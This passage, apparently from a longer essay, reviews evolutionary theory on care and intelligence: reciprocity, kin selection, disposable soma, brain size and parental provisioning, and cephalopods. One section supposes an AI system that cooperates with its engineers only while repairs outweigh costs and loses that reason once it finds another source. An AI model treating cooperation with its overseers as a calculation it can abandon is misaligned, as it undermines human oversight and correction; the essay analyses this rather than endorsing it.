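With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again must be at least one third for helping to do as well as cheating. When both partners help, each gains 3 − 1 = 2 per meeting. If the chance of meeting again is one half, they can expect two meetings, so a helper gains 4 in total and a cheater gains 3. If it is one fifth, they can expect 1.25 meetings, so a helper gains 2.5 and a cheater still gains 3.

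Lifespan affects w because two animals can meet again only if both are alive. Suppose each survives from one meeting to the next with probability s, and if both survive, they find each other with probability 0.8. Then w = 0.8 × s². When s is 0.9, w is about 0.65 and cooperation can last. When s is 0.6, w is about 0.29, just below the threshold. Longer lives therefore favour reciprocity. Reciprocity can fail if both partners know in advance when their last meeting will be. Neither has a reason to help at that meeting, which removes the reason to help at the one before, and so on back to the first. Animals rarely know when they will die, so any meeting may be followed by another.

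Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A single tit-for-tat player among cheats loses c the first time it meets each of them and never gets anything back. Reciprocity is more likely to start if the first to practise it are relatives or neighbours who mostly deal with one another. Similarly, help that the recipient never returns can evolve through the good reputation it earns the helper, but only if the chance that others know that reputation is greater than c ÷ b.

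Intelligence matters more for reciprocity than for helping kin under Hamilton's rule. A reciprocator has to tell partners apart, remember what they did and avoid being exploited. People seem to have a special talent for avoiding exploitation. In one set of experiments, participants look for violations of a rule such as "If you babysit my son, I will give you avocados". Cosmides and colleagues report that people tend to check the cases that would reveal a cheat, even when the strictly logical choice would be to check others. They are much worse at spotting innocent mistakes. Keeping track of reputations also requires following gossip about people one has never met.

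Intelligence supports the exchange of help, but the exchange must still benefit those who take part. A perfect memory would not make it worthwhile to help a partner who was about to leave for good, and a good planner would be quick to foresee the departure. Trivers suggested in 1971 that friendship, gratitude and guilt evolved because they regulate such exchanges. If he was right, selection favoured these feelings because exchange benefited the individuals who had them, even though the feelings are not themselves calculations of benefit.

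### The disposable soma

Death also affects how animals evolve to divide their energy. In 1977 the biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed that animals age because the energy needed for thorough repair is better used for reproduction. His idea is called the disposable soma theory, where "soma", from the Greek for "body", means the body apart from its eggs or sperm. A wild mouse is likely to die of cold or be killed by a predator within a year or two, so most of the energy it used to keep its tissues sound for twenty years would be wasted. It would leave more offspring by using that energy to breed.

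An animal that breeds once a year could have one of two designs. The first repairs itself perfectly, never ages and has 2 young each year. The second skimps on repair and has 3 young each year, but its body wears out after three breeding seasons. If half of all adults die each year from outside causes, the durable animal can expect 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 young in its lifetime and the disposable one 3 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 5.25. If only a tenth die each year, the durable animal can expect 20 and the disposable one about 8. This calculation suits a population in which crowding mainly kills the young. Theorists have shown that under other assumptions, outside deaths may make much less difference to how fast animals age.

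By itself, the theory is about producing offspring, not caring for them. Pacific salmon put almost everything they have into a single spawning and then die, leaving thousands of eggs unattended. Death favours care only when a parent can pass on more of its genes by looking after existing young than by producing extra ones. In such species, death can lower c, which for a parent is largely the future offspring it gives up. If an animal has an even chance of surviving to breed again, and would then raise 2 young, it has an expected 1 future offspring to lose. If its chance is only one in ten, it has 0.2 to lose, and it should be willing to risk much more for the young it already has.

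Mortality therefore has opposing effects on care. When life is short, a parent gives up less future reproduction by investing in its present offspring, but there is also less time for favours to be returned. Intelligent animals that avoid predators and find food in bad years may be less likely to die from external causes, and over generations their lineage may evolve more durable bodies. This changes the trade-offs in how they divide their energy, but whether any should go to others still depends on offspring, relatives or partners.

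### How care reaches strangers

People adopt children, give blood and rescue travellers, even though a stranger has an r of zero in Hamilton's rule and one they will never meet again cannot repay them. Part of the explanation is that selection works through rules of thumb. Animals cannot see genes, so they rely on cues that usually indicated relatedness in the past. Humans like ice cream for a comparable reason. Fat and sugar were scarce and valuable to their ancestors, and the liking persists where both are cheap and often harmful.

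Debra Lieberman and colleagues identified two such signs among siblings in 2007. For an older child, the sign is seeing its mother care for a newborn. A younger child cannot have seen this, so its sign is the years it has spent growing up with the older one. Cosmides and colleagues describe how these signs predict how many favours people did for a sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Younger siblings were more generous the longer the two had lived together as children. The same was true of stepsiblings, and of unrelated adults who had grown up together in the communal children's houses of Israeli kibbutzim. All of them knew who their relatives were, but their feelings followed the signs rather than this knowledge. The kibbutz findings are good evidence that people evolved an attachment to particular people, because a concern for shared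 genes would have vanished once they learned that there were none.

Infants may set off similar responses in adults who are not their parents. Hrdy and Burkart cite findings that a few hours of close contact with a baby raise grandparents' levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and that oxytocin rises throughout a marmoset group after a birth.

Reciprocity can overshoot in the same way. Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) simulated agents that could never be certain whether they would meet a new partner again. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent loses 1 by helping a cheat it will never meet again, but forfeits 5 × 2 = 10 by refusing to help someone who would have been a partner for five rounds. Because the second mistake is worse, selection favoured agents that leaned towards helping. When half of all encounters were one-off and longer relationships averaged ten rounds, the agents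 evolved to cooperate about 90% of the time even when they had rationally concluded that they would probably never see the partner again. With relationships of five rounds, the figure was about 70%.

Some researchers doubt that this explains human generosity. They argue that our ancestors met true strangers often enough for selection to remove a habit that lowered an individual's fitness, and that generosity spread because generous groups outcompeted selfish ones. Cosmides and colleagues reply that generosity evolved in the simulations even when 90% of encounters were one-off, provided that cooperation was rewarding enough or the lasting relationships long enough. On either account, generosity evolved in organisms that reproduce and die. The simulated agents cooperate without expecting a return, which is closer to care than tit-for-tat is, but they have only a probability of cooperating and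 nothing like a concern for the partner's welfare.

An even simpler rule, which biologists call generalised reciprocity, is to help anyone after receiving help from someone. An animal following it doesn't have to remember who helped it. Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse calves that are not their own, and *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* presents data consistent with both this rule and the ordinary exchange of favours.

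Care does not extend equally to everyone, however. Cosmides and colleagues argue that humans have several separate social systems because the behaviour that left the most descendants differed between kinds of relationship. Friends must repay help, for example, while close relatives need not. Hunter-gatherers tend to share food more widely when hunting success depends on luck than when it depends on effort. In many societies, people are shamed for killing a member of their own group but praised for killing a rival from another. A person can be kind to their own group and merciless to outsiders without any error in reasoning.

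Darwin expected reason to extend sympathy from the tribe to the nation and then to all humanity. If separate systems produce care, reason might do this by leading people to see a stranger as, for instance, a brother or a victim of bad luck, so that one of those existing systems responds. Cosmides and colleagues allow for this kind of deliberate reframing.

### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Hamilton's rule belongs to a broader method of accounting called inclusive fitness, which credits each animal with its own offspring plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its actions, weighted by r. It leaves out any offspring the animal has only because other animals helped it. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) attacked the whole method in *The evolution of eusociality*, which is mainly about species such as ants, in which most individuals give up breeding to raise the young of others.

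Nowak and colleagues argue that high relatedness is a consequence of insect societies and not their cause. Biologists had explained these societies by the unusual kinship of ants, bees and wasps. Their unfertilised eggs develop into males, so full sisters have a relatedness of three quarters, whereas a mother and daughter have only one half. A female could apparently pass on more of her genes by raising sisters than by raising daughters. But termites never fitted this explanation, and biologists later found similar societies among mole rats, shrimps and beetles in which both sexes develop from fertilised eggs. Some 70,000 species of parasitic wasps and their relatives also produce males from unfertilised eggs, yet do not form such societies. For Nowak and colleagues, the important factor is a nest that takes a lot of work to build, is easy to defend and is close to food. The members of these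 societies are closely related because young stay in the nest where they were born.

They also object to the mathematics. The usual calculation of inclusive fitness assumes that the effects of different helpers add up. They prove that where the method works, it gives the same answer as ordinary models of natural selection. Suppose a nest has two helpers, and the first adds 3 young but the second adds only 1, because most of the chicks already have enough to eat. If each helper is a sibling of the chicks and gives up 1 offspring of its own to help, helping is worthwhile for the first (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) but not for the second (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). The average b of 2 would suggest that both break even.

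In 2011, 137 biologists signed a reply in *Nature* arguing that inclusive fitness theory had made many successful predictions, for example about the proportion of sons and daughters that insect colonies raise. Defenders could also cite William Hughes and colleagues, who inferred in 2008 that ancestral females of the social ants, bees and wasps mated with only one male. When her mother has only one mate, a female is on average as closely related to her mother's young as to her own, so selection would favour helping even if she were only slightly better at raising siblings than at raising her own young. This evidence makes it harder to treat relatedness as a by-product, although it does not show that nests were unimportant.

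More recent work has narrowed the mathematical disagreement. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) treats the classical rule as one member of a family of rules. Researchers agree that the classical rule works when the effects of helping are linear and independent, and van Veelen derives more complicated rules for when they are not. A commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025), gives the example of help whose value rises and then falls as more is given, which requires a second benefit term and a second measure of relatedness. Allen also warns that nobody can directly measure b and c in nature, because an animal's expected number of offspring depends on countless unknown events. Biologists can estimate them by fitting a line to data from one generation, but by then they already know whether the helpful trait became more common.

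Lutz Fromhage, Michael Jennions and colleagues have proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the help an animal receives. They consider a species that breeds only in pairs, where one partner has to help for the other to produce 2 young. If an animal gets no credit for young that depended on a partner's help, breeding is worth 0 and helping is worth 2r, where r is relatedness, which absurdly favours helping. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, agree that the result is absurd but blame a misreading of Hamilton. His method removes only help beyond what every member of the species normally receives, so breeding is worth 2 and helping a sibling is worth 1. They add that crediting both the giver and the receiver of help would count the same offspring twice.

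These disputes affect how much weight kinship deserves, but not the general idea that care has a biological history. If Nowak and colleagues are right, a machine's lack of kin is a weaker reason to doubt that it would care. But their explanation still relies on parents, young that stay at home, and selection for traits that leave more descendants.

### An agent with no offspring, relatives or fixed lifespan

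Hamilton's rule does not apply to an intelligent agent that was never born, has no young or relatives and does not age, so the rule does not predict that such an agent will be selfish. For two unrelated animals r is zero, and the rule predicts that selection will not favour help that leaves the helper with fewer offspring. For this agent r is undefined because it has no genes to share, and b and c are undefined because they are counts of offspring. Copies of an AI model might seem like identical twins, but the rule would apply to them only if helping affected how many copies there were.

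Parental investment theory explains how parents divide resources among their offspring, so it does not apply to an agent that cannot reproduce. The disposable soma theory describes a trade-off between repairing the body and reproducing, which such an agent does not face. The agent therefore lacks some evolved reasons for harm as well as for care. For example, it has no motive like that of a male lion, which kills other males' cubs in order to father his own.

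The reciprocity condition, w > c ÷ b, can be derived without reference to genes, so b and c can be amounts of anything the agent wants, and w is the chance of future dealings. Suppose an AI system relies on engineers for repairs worth 3 to it and gives up 1 to do work for them in return. The system has no fixed lifespan, so w could be close to 1 if the engineers and their successors stay in business. Cooperation is then easily worthwhile, because w only needs to exceed 1/3. But if the system finds another way to get most of its repairs done, and the engineers' help is now worth only 0.8, c ÷ b rises to 1.25. Since w can't exceed 1, the system loses this reason to cooperate, however long the two sides expect to deal with each other.

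Many people go on helping old friends who can no longer do anything for them. Their ancestors were repaid for helping often enough that evolution favoured motives to help without checking each time for a return. An agent that helps only when doing so serves its own goals has not inherited such motives, so its help is always instrumental.

Theory can show that reproduction, kinship and mortality, acting through natural selection, are enough to produce helping, and it makes a good case that they can produce care. It cannot rule out other possible causes of either. In these models, intelligence only improves help, because the theorists were explaining how selection acts on help and didn't need to give intelligence another role. The models therefore leave open Socrates's view that virtue is a kind of knowledge.

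## Comparative studies: parental investment and large brains

In the evolutionary models, intelligence makes help more effective. Comparisons across species suggest that help also makes intelligence possible, because a young animal cannot gather enough energy on its own to grow a large brain. If so, intelligent animals may tend to have attentive parents even if intelligence doesn't make animals kinder.

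### The energy problem of a growing brain

Brain tissue uses an unusually large amount of energy for its weight, and cutting its supply when food runs short risks lasting damage. According to the expensive brain hypothesis, a species can evolve a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less on something else, such as digestion, growth or reproduction. The Max Planck Society's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (2025) notes, as examples, that monkeys that never go through a hungry season have larger brains than those that do, and that non-migratory birds have larger brains than migratory ones.

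The hypothesis is meant to explain why so many animals have small brains. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* that a larger brain should be useful almost anywhere. Larger-brained species tend to be better at extracting hidden food, escaping predators and surviving where people have introduced them. Yet at the same body size, the average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of the average fish, amphibian or reptile.

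The shortage of energy is worst in the young. A mammal's brain finishes growing before its body does, so a juvenile has to fuel a nearly full-sized brain with the food a small body can gather. Forming and pruning connections between brain cells uses extra energy, and so does the vigorous play that a developing brain seems to need. The brain also does little yet to help the juvenile get food, because skills such as using tools take years of practice.

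Suppose a young ape could gather 60 units of energy a day, while its brain used 30 and the rest of its body used 50. It would be 20 units short each day and would starve long before its brain became useful. If its brain used only 8 units, it could manage alone. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem. Their parental provisioning hypothesis proposes that parents make up the difference, where provisioning means all the energy that parents give their young through eggs, gestation, milk, food or warmth. Consistent with this hypothesis, the brain tends to grow fast across vertebrates while parents provide the energy, and much more slowly once the young must feed themselves.

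On this account, care provides the resources that intelligence requires. This reverses the usual inference that care follows from intelligence. In a country without scholarships or student loans, a medical degree is good evidence that a doctor had well-off parents, but studying medicine did not make the parents rich. Similarly, a large brain may be good evidence that an animal's ancestors fed their young, regardless of how intelligence affects the animal's motives.

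### Newborn size and body temperature

Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) ran the broadest test of these ideas so far in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*. They studied the link between newborn size and adult brain size in 2,580 species, and studied body temperature in 1,059. They used newborn size to measure how much energy parents had provided before hatching or birth.

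A parent with a fixed amount of energy can produce many small young or a few large ones. If 1,000 small eggs yield two survivors, a parent that lays 100 eggs of ten times the size does better only if more than 2% of them survive. Large eggs are therefore a poor investment where predators eat most eggs regardless of size, but they can be worthwhile if the parents protect them. Song and colleagues sorted species into those that abandon their eggs, those that guard them, those that carry them, and those that continue to provide for the embryo, as mammals do during pregnancy. Species that provide more care had larger newborns, relative to the size of the parents, among amphibians, ray-finned fishes (the group that includes most familiar fish) and cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives), but not among reptiles.

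They then used phylogenetic regression to estimate how newborn mass was related to adult brain mass within each class, holding adult body mass constant.

| Class | Effect of newborn mass on brain mass | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.341 | 0.281 to 0.400 |
| Mammals | 0.286 | 0.245 to 0.330 |
| Cartilaginous fishes | 0.183 | 0.075 to 0.286 |
| Lampreys | 0.158 | −0.241 to 0.531 |
| Reptiles | 0.082 | −0.003 to 0.173 |
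| Amphibians | 0.056 | −0.050 to 0.162 |
| Ray-finned fishes | 0.014 | −0.036 to 0.067 |

The data are standardised, so the figure for birds means that, among birds of the same adult size, a newborn heavier by one standard deviation goes with an adult brain heavier by about a third of a standard deviation (all on a logarithmic scale). The effect is clear in birds, mammals and cartilaginous fishes, but about zero in ray-finned fishes. The lamprey figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 14 species.

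Among species that abandon their eggs, newborn size and brain size did not evolve together in any of the four cold-blooded classes tested. They did evolve together in ray-finned fishes that carry their eggs, in reptiles and amphibians that guard them, and in cartilaginous fishes that provision their embryos. If large-brained species needed large newborns regardless of parental care, the relationship should also appear among species that abandon their eggs, unless their newborns are too similar in size to reveal it.

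Having large newborns is not enough for a species to evolve a large brain. Hagfishes and coelacanths have remarkably large young but small brains, and Song and colleagues think cold is the reason. When an animal's body cools, its total energy use falls much more than its brain's does, so the brain uses a larger share of the energy. Brains also work less well when their temperature fluctuates.

In the sample of 1,059 species, newborn mass had an effect of 0.228 and body temperature one of 0.187, with an interaction of 0.109. The interaction means that each effect is stronger when the other factor is high:

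effect of newborn mass = 0.228 + 0.109 × body temperature

The effect of newborn mass is 0.337 in a species whose body temperature is one standard deviation above average. It falls to 0.119 at one standard deviation below average and is nearly zero, at 0.010, at two below. This helps to explain why large young go with large brains in birds and mammals but hardly at all in most fish. The temperatures for fish are rough because the researchers had to use water temperature, and some sharks keep their bodies up to 20 °C warmer than the water.

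Warm bodies usually have fast metabolisms, so a link between body temperature and brain size might only reflect metabolic rate. Song and colleagues tested this with phylogenetic path analysis in 177 birds and 240 mammals, comparing ten causal diagrams that linked brain size to newborn size, body temperature, the temperature of the surroundings and resting metabolic rate. In the diagrams that fitted best, resting metabolic rate had no direct effect on brain size in birds or mammals. Body temperature and newborn size had the main effects, and in birds warmer surroundings went with slightly smaller brains. The analysis was designed to separate the effects of temperature and metabolism, and it is weaker evidence on whether large newborns lead to large brains or the other way round.

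Much of this explanation of brain size therefore concerns heat, which has no obvious connection to kindness. Song and colleagues suggest that warm-bloodedness first evolved for other reasons, perhaps to sustain flight in birds and to let early mammals stay active at night.

### Feeding the young after hatching or birth

Song and colleagues did not have enough data to include what parents provide after hatching or birth. Ducklings find their own food within hours of hatching, whereas young crows stay in the nest and depend on their parents for food. A duckling hatches with the more developed brain, but species whose chicks hatch helpless have larger brains as adults, and parents in these species feed their chicks until the brain is fully grown.

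The contrast is also a matter of degree. Van Schaik and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,176 bird species in which how long parents provisioned their young was closely correlated with adult brain size. Once the analysis accounted for provisioning, most of the usual explanations of large brains, such as group size and the duration of social bonds, added almost nothing. Van Schaik and colleagues caution that raising young and living in groups may draw on the same mental abilities, and that researchers may have measured provisioning more precisely than the other factors.

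In over 80% of mammal species, the mother provides for her young alone. Species in which others help carry or feed the young (allomaternal care) tend to have larger brains, and brain size is more strongly associated with help from the father than with help from other group members. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that fathers are more reliable because the number of other helpers varies. A developing brain needs a constant supply of energy, so intermittent help cannot support a larger one.

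Parents also have to find extra food, choose a safe nest site and keep predators away, and a larger brain may make them better at all three. A larger brain could therefore be a cause of provisioning as well as a result of it, but van Schaik and colleagues warn that most methods for comparing species assume that causation runs in one direction.

### A runaway model of helpless infants and clever parents

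Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, propose that a feedback loop made humans so intelligent. Helpless infants need clever parents, and clever parents have large brains. Their children will have large brains too, so they must be born early, while their heads are still small enough to fit through the birth canal. Early birth makes the infants more helpless, so the next generation of parents has to be cleverer still.

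Their model follows a child through three steps. The first is the growth of the head. If the child's head will have a radius of R centimetres in adulthood, its radius x months after conception is

g = R × e^(−37.1 × e^(−0.42x))

The chance of surviving birth falls as the head approaches and passes 5.48 cm, the typical radius of a newborn's head:

P(survives birth) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(g − 5.48))

The chance of surviving childhood depends on the parent's intelligence, I, and on M, the number of months from birth until the head reaches 99% of its adult size:

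P(survives childhood) = e^(−0.4M ÷ I)

Doubling the parent's intelligence halves the rate at which children die.

For a child born nine months after conception whose head will grow to human adult size (R = 8.4), the first equation gives a head radius of 3.6 cm at birth. A real newborn's head is larger, which shows how rough the model is. The chance of surviving birth is 0.87. The head reaches 99% of its adult size 19.6 months after conception, so M is 10.6. Piantadosi and Kidd set intelligence equal to head radius when they map the chances of survival, so I is 8.4 and the chance of surviving childhood is 0.60. The chance of surviving both birth and childhood is 0.87 × 0.60 = 0.52.

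The same calculation for a head half as large, and for birth at twelve months, gives the following.

| Adult head radius | Age at birth | Survives birth | Survives childhood | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 cm | 9 months | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 8.4 cm | 12 months | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 4.2 cm | 9 months | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 4.2 cm | 12 months | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Three more months in the womb help a small-headed child, who is born more mature and with little trouble, but are disastrous for a large-headed one. The smaller head is better if births come late (0.44 against 0.17), and the larger head is better if they come early (0.52 against 0.36). Selection can therefore push a population toward small heads and late births or toward large heads and early births, depending on where it starts.

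Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations, with small random changes in head size, age at birth and intelligence. Populations that began with large enough brains and early enough births evolved towards even larger brains and earlier births. Others moved towards small brains and late births. The results are sensitive to the settings, and the model doesn't explain how our ancestors reached a starting point from which brains would grow. But it suggests why this feedback loop might occur in mammals and not in birds or reptiles, whose skulls can keep growing after the egg is laid.

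The model assumes parental care. In its equations, a parent's intelligence lowers the child's risk of death, which would happen only if the parent used that intelligence for the child's benefit. At most, then, the model explains how caring for helpless young could select for intelligence.

Piantadosi and Kidd tested whether primates with more helpless infants are also more intelligent, comparing 23 genera and leaving out humans. They used age at weaning to measure infant helplessness and a score combining many laboratory tests to measure adult intelligence. In a phylogenetic regression, weaning later by one standard deviation went with an intelligence score 0.78 standard deviations higher. When they added 18 measures of brain and body size one at a time, this standardised slope stayed between 0.56 and 0.99, though it narrowly missed statistical significance in two cases.

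The relationship is strong for so small a sample, but it also fits other explanations. For example, slow-growing primates might both wean late and have more time to learn. In *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain*, a commentary published with the study, Dunsworth (2016) points out that humans do not fit the pattern. Mothers in traditional societies wean their children at about two and a half to three years, which is early for an ape of our size. Human children are unusual in how long others feed them after weaning, which the measure leaves out. She also notes that nobody has tested the assumption that intelligence is especially important to human parents.

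### Whether shared care came first

Hrdy doubts that a mother's intelligence matters as much as it does in the model. She told the magazine Nautilus that an infant's survival probably depends more on how much support the mother gets from her female relatives. She also objects that mothers find the cries of premature babies unpleasant, which would be odd if early birth had long benefited our ancestors. Kidd agrees that many factors must have contributed to human intelligence.

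Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, argue that cooperative breeding, in which group members other than the parents regularly help to raise the young, came before large brains and helpless infants. They accept that all three now reinforce one another in humans, and ask which could have started the process.

More helpless infants are a poor candidate for the original cause of help with childcare. A mother who could barely raise an infant alone would have lost a more helpless one, so the change could not have spread until she had help. Some researchers have suggested that early birth was itself an advantage because it exposed the developing brain to the world sooner. Burkart and colleagues reply by citing a study of 1.2 million Danish children, in which those born more prematurely had lower school grades at 15 or 16,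 even after the researchers allowed for illness and family background.

Walking upright is also an unlikely trigger, since it evolved millions of years before the human pattern of brain growth. Better food must have been important, but meat is hard to get while carrying a baby, so a mother would have needed someone to hunt for her or to hold the child.

Their main argument is about birth rates. Larger-brained primates grow up more slowly and have fewer young. An ape that first gave birth at 15 and then every six years until she was 39 would have five young. If half survived, she would more than replace herself and a mate. With a larger brain, she might start at 19 and give birth every eight years, so she would have three young by 40. If half survived, that would be 1.5, too few to replace two parents, and the population would shrink until it died out. If helpers fed her weaned children and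 she could give birth every four years, she would have six young by 39 and the population would grow.

Burkart and colleagues estimate that primates that breed without helpers are limited to a brain of about 665 cubic centimetres. Female great apes average between 326 and 434 cubic centimetres, and women average 1,213. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026) uses a similar limit of 700 and notes that every known skull of this extinct human relative held a smaller brain than that. Fossil evidence on whether help with children or large brains came first is still thin, but Burkart and colleagues cite studies of teeth which suggest that early weaning and extensive help both came before very large brains.

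If they are right, care spread beyond mothers before intelligence reached human levels. They suggest that oxytocin and the other hormones behind maternal care came to support care by other adults and then cooperation in general. Primate species that rely more on shared infant care also tend to provide more food for others in experiments. Hawkes (2013), building on Hrdy's work, argues that infants whose mothers had help and soon had another baby needed to win the attention of several caretakers, which would have favoured a strong interest in other people.

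However, shared care cannot be sufficient for a large brain. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, point out that marmosets and tamarins, the only primates besides humans that breed cooperatively, have rather small brains for their size. These monkeys have used the help to produce more young. The energy that helpers save could also go into larger bodies or longer lives, so a theory of large brains also needs to explain why brains were the best use of it. Burkart and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that our ancestors, unlike those of marmosets, were apes that already had large, slowly developing brains when they began to share care.

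Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, finds that brains grew in primates that relied on large groups for protection against predators, and that substantial growth was possible only in species that ate more fruit. He proposes this protection as a benefit that could have made larger brains worth the energy. His account and the provisioning hypothesis can both be true, since a species needs both a use for a larger brain and a way to supply the energy it uses.

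### Brain size is not intelligence, and provisioning is not care

Brain size is a rough proxy for intelligence. Larger-brained species tend to learn better and show more self-control, but part of a large brain may serve sharper senses or finer control of the hands. Researchers also disagree about which measure of brain size to use. *To Merge or not* (2026), a study of how humans and monkeys represent a partner's task, notes that absolute brain size predicts the mental abilities of non-human primates better than brain size relative to body size. Song and colleagues analysed relative size. Large brains can also evolve for reasons other than parental care, as *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) shows for octopuses and squid.

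The gap between provisioning and care is wider, because care depends on motive. A bird can form a large, energy-rich yolk without wanting anything for her chick, and a placenta works without any motive. The slopes for newborn mass are therefore evidence about energy, and only indirectly about what parents want.

Feeding after birth is closer to care, because the parent has to act. A swallow that brings insects to the nest hundreds of times a day might want her chicks to thrive, or might just have an urge to put food into open beaks. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (2026) describes how, in species where only the mother provides care, her caregiving is closely tied to her reproductive state, whereas fathers and other helpers can begin to care for infants through social contact and experience. A motive that can arise without pregnancy is more likely to extend to another animal's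 young. But nobody has measured such motives in anywhere near 2,580 species, so the regressions cannot test whether brain size is correlated with care itself.

### Body size as both cause and consequence

The link between provisioning and brain size may be stronger or weaker than the published slopes suggest. Researchers nearly always hold body size constant, because large animals have large brains. Walmsley and Morrissey (2021), in *Causation, not collinearity*, explain that holding body size constant works if body size influences brain size, but can mislead if brain size also influences body size. Selection for larger brains may produce larger bodies as a side effect, since many of the same genes affect both.

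Suppose that provisioning (P) increases brain size, which in turn increases body size:

brain = P + u

body = brain + v

where u and v are independent noise, and P, u and v each have a variance of 1. The true effect of provisioning on the brain is 1, and a simple regression of brain on P finds it. Adding body size to the regression gives

brain = 0.5P + 0.5 × body

and the apparent effect of provisioning falls to a half. The error comes from treating a consequence of brain size as one of its causes.

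If provisioning instead enlarges the brain only by enlarging the body, its direct effect on brain size is zero, and only the regression that includes body size estimates this correctly. If both processes operate at once, as Walmsley and Morrissey think we should expect from evolutionary theory, neither regression gives the correct direct effect.

They derive an estimator that allows for influence in both directions, but it may need many more species than most studies have when traits are as closely linked as brain and body size. When they applied it to data from earlier studies, the effects on brain size usually had the same sign as in ordinary multiple regression but often differed in magnitude. This is fairly reassuring about the direction of the results in birds and mammals, but less so about exact figures such as 0.341 and 0.286.

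Researchers who used brain size to predict parental care could wrongly conclude that body size had no effect. Smeele (2022), in *Using relative brain size as predictor variable*, simulated species in which relative brain size and body size both affected a third trait. Multiple regression estimated the effect of brain size correctly, but it estimated the effect of body size as about zero when it was actually 1.

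### Energy without a parent

An AI system also uses a great deal of energy before it can do anything useful. A company pays for the electricity used in training, and may do so only because it expects a profit. Nobody has to care about the system for its own sake, and the system needs no ancestors that fed their young. If provisioning by parents is what allowed birds and mammals to evolve large brains, then a clever bird or mammal very probably comes from a line of attentive parents. An AI system's intelligence is not evidence of a similar history, because a company supplied the energy for its training.

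## Species in which intelligence and care come apart

In birds and mammals, parents usually supply the energy to grow a large brain. Octopuses have large brains too, but an octopus mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, and her young have to find their own food from the start. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish (all molluscs called cephalopods) are the best-known examples of intelligent animals that do little for one another. Some insects, by contrast, are attentive parents despite having tiny brains.

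### Intelligence in animals that live alone

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, compared with about a million in a honeybee. According to the review *Cephalopod Behavior* (Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues, 2022), an octopus can learn within tens of trials to attack one shape and leave another alone. Cuttlefish that bite into a shrimp coated with bitter quinine also soon learn to choose other prey, and they remember this for a long time. Experimenters have also reported play, tool use and learning by watching others in cephalopods.

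Cuttlefish can also keep track of time. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* describes experiments in which cuttlefish learned that a less preferred food would return to one place after an hour and a preferred food to another only after three. To choose the right place, they had to remember what they had eaten, where, and how long ago. Other cuttlefish passed up a snack and waited between 50 and 130 seconds for a better one. Some turned away from the snack while they waited, as chimpanzees, parrots and dogs do, according to Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*. The researchers also found a link between self-control and learning performance, previously known only in primates, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast learning cuttlefish pass snacking test*.

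Most cephalopods use these abilities while living alone. They typically live short lives, breed once and die, and many eat their own kind. Some squid swim in schools, but octopuses mostly avoid each other, though they can tell a familiar octopus from a stranger. Ponte and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of octopuses first lived on either side of a clear barrier. When the experimenters put them together, these pairs touched each other less than strangers did. In the wild, this ability probably helps neighbours avoid fights. Reciprocity also depends on telling partners apart, but octopuses don't seem to exchange favours.

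Some researchers doubt that an octopus and an ape are intelligent in the same sense. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be separated from an animal's body and senses. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an amputated arm keeps exploring in complex ways. They also reject brain size as a measure of intelligence. But they accept that distantly related animals can behave intelligently, as long as nobody assumes that similar processes produce the behaviour. Intelligence here means what an animal can learn and solve, so octopuses count as intelligent. The objection weakens any ranking of octopuses against crows or monkeys, however, and it leaves open that the processes behind primate intelligence are connected with care in some way that those of an octopus are not.

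### Which cephalopods have the largest brains

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, by Kiran Basava and colleagues, tests whether schooling squid have larger brains than solitary species, as they should if group living made large brains worthwhile. It starts from a mathematical model in which a larger brain uses more energy but holds more knowledge that helps an animal survive or breed. The model's designers had social animals such as primates in mind, but it unexpectedly also allowed for large brains in animals that learn alone by trial and error, provided that what they learn brings in enough calories to feed the brain. Among such animals, large brains should therefore be found in rich, complicated habitats and have little or no connection with group living, or even a negative one.

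The researchers registered their predictions in advance and searched 3,933 papers for information on the 79 species with usable brain measurements. They controlled for body size and for how closely the species are related. The figures below are in standard deviations of log brain size.

- Species that live on or near the seafloor had brains 0.58 larger than species of open water (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07).
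- Brains were smaller in species that stay deeper. Each standard deviation of minimum depth went with a brain 0.17 smaller (0.04 to 0.28).
- Schooling species had brains 0.26 smaller than the rest, but the interval ran from 0.60 smaller to 0.17 larger, so there may be no difference.

The estimate was almost the same, at 0.24 smaller, among the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish, so the last result was not due only to octopuses, which are solitary and have large brains. The only hint of a social effect came from 11 species that tolerate company but do not school. They had somewhat larger brains, but they are few and have little else in common.

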